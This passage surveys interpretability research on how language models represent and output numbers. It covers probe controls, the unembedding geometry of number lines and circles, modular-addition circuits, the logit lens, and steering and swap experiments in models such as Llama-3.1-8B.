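Researchers have long tested probes on integers that were not in the training set, because a probe trained and tested on the same integers can memorise a value for each one, even if their vectors have no order. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) used this precaution with word embeddings, on integers, decimals, number words and negative numbers.

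Held-out integers are a strong test when each integer has its own token, as the zero accuracy on shuffled embeddings shows. The test is weaker when each digit is a token. A probe that has never seen 570 has still seen 5, 7 and 0 in the same places, and can compute

n = 100a + 10b + c

from the three digits a, b and c. An untrained network might pass if it merely carried information about the digits to the last position. The same architecture with random weights is therefore a necessary comparison for these models.

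Holding out a whole range of integers tests whether the probe's formula matches the layout. A value probe can fit a logarithmic scale well over a short range but extrapolate badly. When fitted to the integers from 100 to 500 on such a scale, it predicts about 630 for 999, whereas on an evenly spaced line it would predict 999 correctly. This control does not reliably expose random features, though. When Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes near the centre of the range and tested them further out, the probe on the random network with 1,024 features still had an R² of 0.89.

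Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced this control for grammatical categories. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. A good probe should be accurate on the real task and inaccurate on the random one. In that study, the gap in accuracy between the two tasks was larger for linear probes than for small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

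To test for memorisation, the researcher would assign each integer a random value, train the probe to predict these values, and test it on the same integers in new sentences. Testing on held-out integers would not detect memorisation, because no probe could predict their random values better than chance.

A probe's high accuracy on random labels can depend on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when random weights replaced the model's pretrained ones. A probe can memorise labels more easily when the vectors for different words are well separated.

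As another control, Zhu and colleagues tried to read the second number of a sum at positions before it had appeared, where the model cannot know it. The probe did about as well as it did on random numbers of the same length, so its success at later positions must depend on the model having read the number.

Even a well-controlled probe may predict a model's performance poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) examined models that turn a passage into a single vector for use in search. The researchers trained a linear probe on 70 percent of the passages to recover the number in each, then tested it on the rest. The probe worked better on encoder models, which are built to represent text, than on models adapted from large language models. Yet the adapted models were better at finding the passage with the right number.

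## How the unembedding turns a direction into a number token

A probe outputs a number, but a language model has to choose a token. The logit of the token for the integer k is

logit_k = u_k · h + c_k

where u_k is the token's unembedding vector and c_k is a bias, which many language models leave out. The token with the highest logit wins. Llama-3's tokens for 0 to 999 will serve as the example, leaving aside all tokens that are not numbers.

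### One direction without constants

Suppose that h contains only a number, h = n v, and that there are no biases. Writing a_k for u_k · v, the logits are

logit_k = n a_k

As in the bias-free networks described earlier, the model gives one answer for all positive integers (the token with the largest a_k) and another for all negative integers (the token with the smallest a_k), and the tokens tie at zero. At most two of the 1,000 tokens can therefore have the highest logit without a tie. If a_k = k, for example, the model answers 999 for every positive integer and 0 for every negative one.

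Two possible top-scoring tokens are enough for choosing between a plus and a minus sign, but not for choosing a number. The small subtraction transformer has nearly opposite output vectors for the two sign tokens.

### Constants that let every integer win

Large tokens win because their logits rise fastest with n, so the remedy is to give them a handicap. Let a_k = s k for some positive strength s, and add the constant −s k²/2 to each logit:

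logit_k = s n k − s k²/2 = s n²/2 − s(n − k)²/2

The term s n²/2 is the same for every token, so softmax ignores it. The other term is 0 when k = n and negative otherwise, so the correct token always wins. For n = 3 and s = 1, the logits are:

| Token k | n k | Constant | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12 | −8 | 4 |
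| 5 | 15 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 18 | −18 | 0 |

The constants can come from the biases, with c_k = −s k²/2, or from an offset in the activations, with h = n v + b and u_k · b = −s k²/2.

An offset and biases have different effects in a transformer because the final normalisation comes before the unembedding. Without an offset, normalisation keeps only the sign of n, so biases alone let the model predict at most three different tokens, one for all positive integers, one for all negative integers and one for zero. With an offset, the correct token still has the highest logit, but its margin over the others shrinks as n grows.

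### What a number line costs

Before normalisation, the correct token leads each of its two neighbours by s/2, which gives it a probability of about

1 / (1 + 2e^(−s/2))

To reach 99 percent, s has to be about 10.6, for a lead of 5.3. The constant for 999 is then about −5.3 million.

Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 5 million, the numbers it can represent are 32,768 apart, so a lead of 5.3 is lost to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap is 0.5, which would be just about small enough to preserve the lead. Placing the origin at 500 instead of 0 reduces the largest constant only by a factor of four.

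Choosing the a_k and the constants differently doesn't help. Call the constants C_k, and suppose that each correct token must lead its neighbours by at least m. Comparing the tokens k and k + 1 at n = k and at n = k + 1 gives

C_k − C_{k+1} ≥ m + k(a_{k+1} − a_k)

C_{k+1} − C_k ≥ m − (k + 1)(a_{k+1} − a_k)

Adding the two lines gives a_{k+1} − a_k ≥ 2m, and putting this into the first line gives C_k − C_{k+1} ≥ (2k + 1)m. From 0 to K, the constants must therefore fall by at least

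(1 + 3 + 5 + ... + (2K − 1)) m = K² m

With K = 999 and m = 5.3, this is again 5.3 million.

A logarithmic scale requires even larger values. If the activations hold log n instead of n, the same construction works with log k in place of k, but log 998 and log 999 differ by only 0.001. A 99 percent probability for 999 then requires an s of about 10 million and a constant of about −250 million.

### Why several circles are cheaper

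If n lies on a circle of period T, the token vectors can lie on a circle too:

h = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)) and u_k = s (cos(2πk/T), sin(2πk/T))

The dot product of two such vectors depends only on the angle between them, so

logit_k = s cos(2π(n − k)/T)

The logit is highest at k = n without any constants, and no logit is above s. The difficulty is that the lead over a neighbouring integer, s(1 − cos(2π/T)), shrinks as the period T grows. At T = 10 the lead is 0.19s, but a circle of period 10 cannot distinguish 17 from 27. At T = 1,000 every integer from 0 to 999 has its own point on the circle, but the lead is only about 0.00002s.

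If each logit is a sum of cosines for several periods, integers that are hard to tell apart on one circle can be separated on another. With periods of 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000, the closest competitors of 570 are 470, 560, 580 and 670, and the logit for 570 is higher than each of theirs by about 0.19s. The table compares what the three layouts need to give the correct token a probability of 99 percent over the range from 0 to 999.

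| Layout | Strength s | Largest logit | Gap between bfloat16 numbers of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number line with constants | 10.6 | 5.3 million | 32,768 |
| One circle, period 1,000 | 268,000 | 268,000 | 2,048 |
| Five circles | 31 | 156 | 1 |

Only the five circles keep the gap well below the required lead of 5 or 6. GPT-2 models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the vectors that score GPT-2-XL's answers also have the peaks at short periods that Zhou and colleagues found in its embeddings.

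Neither layout gives the size of a negative answer when the only number tokens are 0 to 999. For −30, a signed number line gives the token 0 the highest logit, and circles with periods up to 100 don't distinguish −30 from 70. The base models that write the right size but omit the minus sign must therefore convert −30 to 30, or compute 30 directly, before the unembedding.

### Transformers that add on a circle

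Like the subtraction transformer, small transformers trained on modular addition (finding the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p) score their answers with sums of cosines. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such a network in 2023 and found that it places a and b on circles of a few frequencies, and that each frequency ω adds a term proportional to cos(ω(a + b − k)) to the logit of the candidate answer k. The researchers did not explain how the MLP produces these terms.

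*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for a variant with p = 59 whose attention gives a and b equal, fixed weights. The attention heads average the two points on each circle, which are at angles ωa and ωb. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle ω(a + b)/2, |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| from the centre. To score the answers, the MLP has to double this angle to ω(a + b).

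Each neuron has its own phase φ. Apart from the distance factor, it outputs ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) and passes this to the logit of k with a weight proportional to cos(ωk + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly, the sum over the neurons approximates an integral with an exact solution:

∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(ωk + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − k))

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the textbook method of estimating an area.

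The weights fit this account closely. In the main model, the output phase of nearly every neuron is twice its input phase, and the phases are roughly evenly spaced. Yip and colleagues report that the results generalise to 150 other transformers. The integral is also precise enough that they used it to prove bounds on the MLP's error without running the MLP on every input.

The distance factor is a weakness of this method. When a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is the centre, and the circle's frequency contributes nothing to the logits. The networks compensate with secondary frequencies that are twice the main ones.

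As in the subtraction transformer, a single frequency would not be enough. Because 59 is prime, every frequency visits all 59 points of the circle in some order, so the correct answer always has two neighbours that score only 0.6 percent less. Different frequencies have different neighbours, so adding them up increases the lead. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove how many frequencies are enough. If m frequencies are chosen at random and

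m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm. For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for p = 59, seven for p = 1,000 and thirteen for p = 1,000,000.

Trained networks follow the same trend. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks on many values of p, both prime and composite, and the number of frequencies they learned grew roughly with the logarithm of p. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which learns every possible frequency.

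### Tokens that can never win

On a number line without constants, the tokens from 1 to 998 can never win because each of their values a_k lies between those of 0 and 999. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, prove the general version for any number of dimensions. If a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors,

u_k = λ_1 u_1 + λ_2 u_2 + ..., with non-negative weights that sum to 1,

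then without biases its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the values that go into it. In geometric terms, the token lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

The constants from the number line solve this by adding a dimension. They move the token for k to the point (k, −k²/2). These points lie on a parabola, and no point on a parabola or a circle is an average of other points on it.

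Demeter and colleagues looked for such tokens in small recurrent language models. They measured the highest probability that each word reached anywhere in the training text. In a model with 50 dimensions, this averaged 0.004 percent for the top 500 words inside the hull and 44 percent for the top 500 other words. With 200 dimensions, the averages were 0.1 and 99 percent. Their method for finding words inside the hull was approximate, so some of the words they classified as inside may not have been.

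Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that also handles biases. For each token, it either finds an h that makes the token win or proves that none exists. In seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, every token could win. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never win, but nearly all of these were rare fragments such as stray characters. All 13 were among 32 models for which Grivas and colleagues had skipped tokens containing digits, so the result does not cover numbers in those models. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two other language models and found no tokens that could never win.

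If the unembedding has a bias, which token has the highest logit can depend on the length of h as well as its direction. Grivas and colleagues point out that some tokens then have the highest logit only when h is within a bounded region. The number line is an example, since 17 has the highest logit only when the value along v is between 16.5 and 17.5.

A token may be hard to learn even when the unembedding can give it the highest logit. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give any token the highest logit, whatever the vocabulary size, if the token vectors are placed on a circle. They then trained transformers with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. The models learned the language with 1,024 symbols, but none of the learning rates tested worked properly with 131,072.

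Godey and Artzi blame the unembedding, because the training signal has one entry per token and has to pass back through far fewer dimensions. In pretrained models, this removes 95 to 99 percent of the signal's size. But the larger vocabularies also had fewer examples per symbol. With about 640,000 training sequences in total, the smallest vocabulary had 625 per symbol and the largest had about 5. An experiment with a fixed number of sequences per symbol would distinguish between the two explanations.

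### Raising every later year

Some prompts have many correct number tokens. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model put most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. Attention heads bring information about the starting year to the last position, where late MLPs raise the logits of later years.

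A magnitude direction alone cannot do this well. If the logits rise steadily with k, the model gives 99 a higher probability than 33, and a slope steep enough to suppress 32 puts nearly all the probability on the last few years. The logits have to jump between 32 and 33 and should be fairly level on either side.

A model needs more dimensions to spread probability over many tokens than to choose one. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves that a model needs 2k dimensions to be able to divide its probability equally among any k tokens of its vocabulary. For k = 1 that is two dimensions, which matches the circle and the parabola. The proof uses cyclic polytopes, shapes whose corners can be placed at (t, t², t³, ...), a generalisation of the parabola to more dimensions.

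There are 67 endings from 33 to 99, so 134 dimensions would be enough, and GPT-2 small has 768. The real requirement may be lower, because the model only needs the 100 sets of the form "all endings after n", not every possible set of 67 tokens. Zucchet and colleagues also find that the requirement rises by a logarithmic factor if the activations are slightly inaccurate. Approximate probabilities for the most likely tokens are easier to produce. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random unembedding can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of them.

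### Reading the middle layers through the unembedding

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the network ended there. It requires no fitting and gives a ranking of tokens at every layer, but it can miss a number that a linear probe recovers at the same layer.

The unembedding might not read the direction that holds the number. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so only the differences u_k − u_j between unembedding vectors matter. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that any part of the hidden state h perpendicular to all these differences has no effect on those probabilities. A probe can still read that part, because its weights do not have to come from the unembedding.

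In a model with more than 100,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions, few directions are likely to have no effect on the output, but some have a much weaker effect than others. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) ranks directions by how widely the tokens' vectors spread along them, which determines how strongly the unembedding amplifies each one. A probe can compensate for a weakly amplified direction with a large weight, while the lens has to use the network's own vectors. As the paper's title indicates, a weakly amplified direction can still be important.

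The lens also depends on constants that later layers may not have written yet. Suppose that a middle layer has written n v in full, but only half of the offset that supplies the constants −s k²/2. The lens then gives

logit_k = s n k − s k²/4

which is highest at k = 2n, so it reads 17 as 34. Without any offset, it reads every positive integer as 999. A linear probe fitted at that layer would recover 17 in both cases, because its intercept adapts to whatever offset is there.

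Finally, the lens reads activations as predictions of the next token, but a network may represent a number for another purpose. At the equals sign in "16 − 46 =", the network needs both operands, though neither is the next token. TunedLens reduces the problem of unfinished offsets with an affine correction for each layer, but this correction is fitted to the model's next-token predictions. This may be why TunedLens recovered much less of long numbers than the sinusoidal probe did.

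At the last layer, the logit lens performs the same computation the network uses to produce its logits. Any part of h that doesn't change the differences between those logits cannot affect the next token, even if a probe can decode it accurately.

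## Whether networks use these directions

To test whether a network uses a direction that a probe can read, researchers change the activations along that direction during a run and compare the output with their prediction. They can add a direction to the activations, swap the activations in a subspace between two inputs, or remove neurons.

### What each intervention can prove

Adding a direction u replaces the activation vector h with

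h′ = h + α u

where α sets the strength. If the model's answer rises steadily with α, later layers respond to u much as they would to a larger number. But h′ may be a vector that no input would produce, so this doesn't show that the network normally stores the number along u.

A swap takes its new value from a real input. The researcher runs the network on a source and a target, then replaces the part of the target's vector that lies in a chosen subspace:

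h′ = h_target + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_target)

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. If the subspace holds only the number, then after the swap the network should complete the target as if it contained the source's number. The test is demanding because the researcher predicts the exact answer. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. To find R, many researchers use distributed alignment search, which adjusts R until swaps on training pairs work. They then test R on new pairs.

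Removing neurons, usually by setting their outputs to zero, tests whether the network depends on them. It does not show what the neurons do, as was the case with the small subtraction transformer.

Most swaps give no information about a constant offset. If the network represents the number in both inputs as n v + b, then b cancels in h_source − h_target. A swap could transfer b only if one of the two inputs contained no number.

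### Moving a birth year

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) added directions to the activations of Llama 2 models while asking for facts such as the year Karl Popper was born. They studied six properties, including birth year, population and longitude. For each property, they recorded activations at the names of 1,000 people or places and used partial least squares to find directions that predict the model's own answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, seven directions together predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91.

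They then added multiples of one direction at a time. The largest weight they used was 1. Without any change, the model correctly answers that Popper was born in 1902.

| Weight | Answer, direction 1 | Answer, direction 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Direction 1 correlates most closely with birth year, but direction 5 changed the model's answer more steadily, so the best direction for reading a number is not always the best one for changing it. Across 100 people whom the researchers had not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the weight and the model's answer averaged 0.84.

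The order of the answers was more reliable than their size. For the German town of Zittau, the model's population estimate went from 40,000 to 10 million at the first small step and later to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model jumps between numbers common in its training data.

The direction might represent something other than a year, since the model is given a name such as Karl Popper's rather than a number. A direction for how modern a person seems, for example, could also make the model choose later years. Some of the side effects fit a broader meaning like this. Moving along the birth-year direction also changed the model's answers about years of death, with a correlation of 0.68, though this might be expected because people born later usually die later. In the 7-billion-parameter model, moving along a property's direction changed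 answers about that property with an average correlation of 0.65 and answers about other properties with an average of 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model may use a shared subspace for small and large, which it converts into a year or a height depending on the question. In the larger model, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58.

Longitude and latitude can be negative, but the main results do not separate negative values from positive ones or single out zero. The researchers also left open whether a model uses two people's positions along the birth-year direction to answer which of them was born first. Yuchi and colleagues' probe for the larger of two numbers doesn't show whether a model uses a direction to make such comparisons, because the probe only reads activations.

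### How strong a push should be

The effect of adding a direction depends on how far it moves the vector. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited this kind of experiment on 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The directions in this part of the audit stood for concepts such as Paris and Einstein, not for numbers, signs or zero.

With a standard procedure, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer. The procedure had three weaknesses:

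- It measured strength in raw units. The same raw setting moved the vector by anything from 12 to 27 percent of its length, depending on the model.
- It scored only the probability of the first token of the target word.
- It used the same layer and strength for every model.

The trend disappeared when the researchers corrected any one of these. They recommend setting the strength as a fraction c of the vector's own length:

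h′ = h + c |h| u, where u has length 1

They also chose the steering layer and strength on some concepts and tested them on others. The direction for Paris had to make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, the direction for Tokyo had to do the opposite, and random directions had to do neither. Steering still worked at every model size, with no significant trend across sizes, though the test was too weak to rule out a moderate one.

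As the strength of the push, c, increased, the effect rose, peaked and then fell. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, pushing along a Paris direction at c = 0.2 moved a story to a Parisian street, while at c = 0.35 the model just repeated "Parisian" and "Paris".

The audit is relevant to Heinzerling and Inui's comparison of two Llama 2 models. They chose the layers and token positions by searching on one property, then used them for all their experiments. That choice could partly explain why the larger model's directions were more specific. This objection does not apply to the basic finding that answers move in order within one model.

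### Swapping a count in recurrent networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to repeat quantities from 1 to 20, using sequences that contained no numerals. Given the input D D D T, for example, where T marks the end of the demonstration, a network has to output R R R and an end token. Most of the experiments used two kinds of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM, which read one token at a time and store all the information they retain from earlier tokens in a hidden state.

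A simple program for this task needs a count and a variable for the phase. The count goes up by one at each D and down by one at each R, and the program stops when the count returns to zero in the response phase. If a network works this way, swapping the subspace that holds the count should change how many more tokens the network writes.

The researchers also swapped counts of zero. In one example, the count after D T R is 0, so the network should stop. Replacing this count with the 3 from D D D should make it write three more Rs. In another example, the count of 0 from D D T R R replaces the count of 1 after a single D. The sequence then continues with D T, and the network should write one R instead of two because the count no longer includes the first D. The count never becomes negative, so these swaps do not test how the network represents sign.

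The table gives the percentage of successful swaps for two versions of the task. In one, the demonstration and response tokens differ, and there are three possible demonstration tokens. In the other, demonstrations and responses use the same token. "Count" is the variable that goes up and down. "Demonstrations" is a variable from an alternative program that keeps separate totals for the two phases and stops when they match. A "rotation" is the usual swap between perpendicular subspaces.

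| Network | Tokens | Variable | Rotation | Linear function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | different | count | 95 | 99 |
| GRU | different | demonstrations | 48 | 92 |
| GRU | same | count | 37 | 99 |
| GRU | same | demonstrations | 25 | 97 |
| LSTM | different | count | 99 | 99 |
| LSTM | different | demonstrations | 54 | 98 |
| LSTM | same | count | 96 | 99 |
| LSTM | same | demonstrations | 86 | 98 |

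When the tokens differ, the results from rotations clearly favour the count that goes up and down. A GRU's state shows the same pattern along its main directions of variation. It moves along a line during the demonstration, jumps sideways at T, and moves back along a parallel line during the response.

Rotations fail on the GRU when both phases use the same token. Its state still jumps to a parallel line, but it returns to the start of that line and moves in the same direction as before, in steps whose size depends on the quantity. Neither program describes this behavior well.

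### What a linear function adds to a rotation

A rotation can swap a count cleanly only if the network stores the count and the phase in perpendicular subspaces. Suppose that a state with two entries is

h = n (1, 0) + p (1, 1)

where n is the count and p is 0 in the demonstration and 1 in the response. A source with n = 3 and p = 0 is at (3, 0), and a target with n = 1 and p = 1 is at (2, 1). Giving the target a count of 3 should move it to (4, 1). But swapping the component along the count's direction, (1, 0), moves it to (3, 1), where the count is only 2. The phase also contributes to the first entry, so the swap changes both.

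A more general swap reads the count with one vector w and changes it along another vector v:

h′ = h_target + v (w · h_source − w · h_target), with w · v = 1

Here the phase does not affect the dot product with w = (1, −1). That product is 3 for the source and 1 for the target, so the swap adds 2v to the target and gives the correct (4, 1). As in the earlier distinction between probe vectors and representation vectors, the swap uses w to measure the value and v to change it.

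Grant and colleagues allow such swaps by replacing the rotation with a linear function X(h + b), where X is an invertible matrix and b is a constant vector. This raised the GRU's score in the same-token task from 37 to 99 percent. The constant b cancels when the function is undone after the swap, so it did not contribute to the improvement, and training on swaps cannot determine its value. The result is therefore not evidence for or against an offset in the network.

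The extra freedom makes the test less informative about the network's own method. The count equals the demonstrations minus the responses, so a linear function can convert one program's variables into the other's, and both programs then score above 90 percent. But the function cannot fit every program. A third program, whose step size depends on the quantity, scores only 72 percent in the different-token GRU and 89 percent in the same-token GRU. The researchers conclude that they can recover and control a count in the same-token GRU, but they do not conclude that the network has a distinct variable for it.

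Most of these swaps replaced subspaces of 16 or 64 dimensions. When the linear function was limited to one dimension, swaps of the count still succeeded 94 percent of the time in the GRU with different tokens, but 68 percent with the same token. A single direction therefore carries most of the count in the first case. Swapping individual neurons works much less well. In one small LSTM, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both of them worked only 40 percent of the time.

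The counts were also less exact than variables in a computer program. In a GRU with different tokens, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. This may be partly because larger counts were rarer in training.

Two-layer transformers solved the task differently. Replacing the whole activation vector at the latest position after the first layer left the output unchanged about 96 percent of the time, so these transformers do not keep a running count there. They seem to add up the earlier tokens again at each step. Grant and colleagues describe each demonstration token as worth +1, each response token as worth −1, and each token the network should ignore as worth 0. Swapping these values worked 80 to 94 percent of the time in transformers with one common way of encoding positions. This comes closest to an intervention on a sign, but the swap may only make the network treat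 one type of token as another.

### How Llama adds six to August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used all three kinds of intervention on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle, as Engels and colleagues found in other models, and could in principle answer by moving halfway round.

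The model's mistakes already suggest this. It was right every time when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent of the time when the answer fell in the next year or later. If the model added months by moving around a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing June.

The researchers used distributed alignment search at the last token of the question to follow the calculation:

1. Attention copies the 6 to this position around layer 15, and the month arrives by layer 18. Just before the MLP at layer 18, swaps can change the month or the 6 separately, with 93 and 98 percent accuracy.
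2. The MLP at layer 18 combines them. After it, swapping the month on its own no longer works well, but swapping the result does, with 85 percent accuracy.
3. Later layers turn the result into a month. Probes do not reliably find the answer's position on a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

Swapping results between tasks shows that the model represents the result at layer 18 as a number. Putting the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition question tended to make the model answer 14 (8 + 6), not 2 or February. Across the months questions, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time and never answered with a month. It also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March.

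The opposite swap worked too. When the result of 6 + 8 was swapped into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Accuracy on such swaps was close to normal for months and at least 40 percent for weekdays and hours.

These swaps also show where many of the model's mistakes occur. When the model answered a question wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the swap into addition still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

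The score of more than 60 percent counts answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14, as correct. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent hundreds in questions about months because these questions never require them. The errors also fit a code made of circles with the periods they found, which were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle, as is −86. Swapping these circles alone therefore could not transfer a sign.

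### Steering at ten times the natural size

To test the circles directly, Feucht and colleagues fitted linear probes with intercepts to ordinary addition questions. For each period T, one probe predicts the sine and another the cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the sum. Together they give a point, whose distance from the origin is r. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probes would read

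α r sin(2πn′/T) and α r cos(2πn′/T)

for a new sum n′. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and changing it to 6 should produce June instead of July.

The intercepts cancel any constant offset, which would otherwise distort both the angle and r.

On average, the probability moved to the intended answers in all four tasks, even though the probes came only from addition. But the steering used α = 10, which put the point ten times as far from the centre of its circle as it naturally sits. With α = 1, it would have moved round the circle at its natural distance. In their post for Goodfire, the researchers acknowledge that the circles were "many times the naturally occurring value" and call the account compelling but incomplete. Results also varied between questions. Steering largely failed for "three months after January" but mostly worked for "seven months after January".

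Because α is large, this experiment shows what the circles can do when they dominate the activations. The swaps between tasks are better evidence of normal use, because the swapped values come from real inputs.

Zero was one of the steering targets for addition, hours and weekdays. Because zero has its own point on each circle, steering towards it does not erase the number. The researchers included no negative targets and left questions such as "four months before July" for other work.

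Results for weekdays are the least consistent. Swapping weekdays into addition problems gave sums that were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

### The 28 neurons that do the adding

The researchers searched for the neurons responsible by selecting those at layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely in the subspace that holds the sum. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer, passed their threshold. They form one group for each period, and each group writes to the circle with that period.

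Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two values computed from the activation vector. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. This helps with addition because, as in the subtraction transformer, multiplying a wave in one number by a wave in another produces a wave in the sum of the two numbers.

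The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the researchers changed the outputs of these neurons. In the "only these" column, they set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero. The three cyclic tasks cover additions of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only these | These removed | These reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 86 | 24 | 3 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 15 |
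| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 20 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 16 |

Removing thousands of other neurons did much less harm than removing these 28, which suggests that the damage wasn't just a general effect of removing neurons. The result is weaker for some other wordings. On a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39 percent to 23 percent without the 28 neurons and to 20 percent with only those 28, so the model must also have needed other neurons in that layer.

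Reversing a neuron's output moves its contribution to the opposite side of the circle, which adds half a period. Turning n into −n would instead reflect the circle, so the last column does not test negative numbers.

Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing only these two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours. This supports the idea that models use a circle of period 2 to separate adjacent integers.

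### Neurons that respond to "17" and "seventeen"

The addition neurons behave similarly whether the input is a number or a month. Wu and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that also behave similarly for digits and number words. They recorded neurons while models read "The number is 17" or "The number is seventeen", for every integer from 1 to 40.

All 17 models had neurons whose activity closely followed the size of the number. When the researchers ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rose or fell. When they used a quadratic fit instead, up to 43 percent of the top 30 neurons in a model peaked in the middle of the range.

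These peaks are consistent with a magnitude direction. The recorded activity is the product of a neuron's two readings, so a neuron whose readings are roughly n and 36 − n peaks at n = 18 even if the network represents n along a straight line.

The researchers compared how the neurons with peaks responded to numbers written as digits and as words. The average correlation was 0.59 to 0.70 in most of the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, against 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. In Qwen models it ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. An atypical neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, with a peak near 18, reached 0.96. The neurons therefore respond partly to the value and partly to how the number is written.

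Wu and colleagues did not change the activity of these neurons, so the recordings cannot show whether the models use them. When they raised the activity of single neurons that were selective for other concepts, the output got worse and the concept did not appear. The recordings also covered only the range from 1 to 40, so they do not show how such neurons respond to zero or negative numbers.
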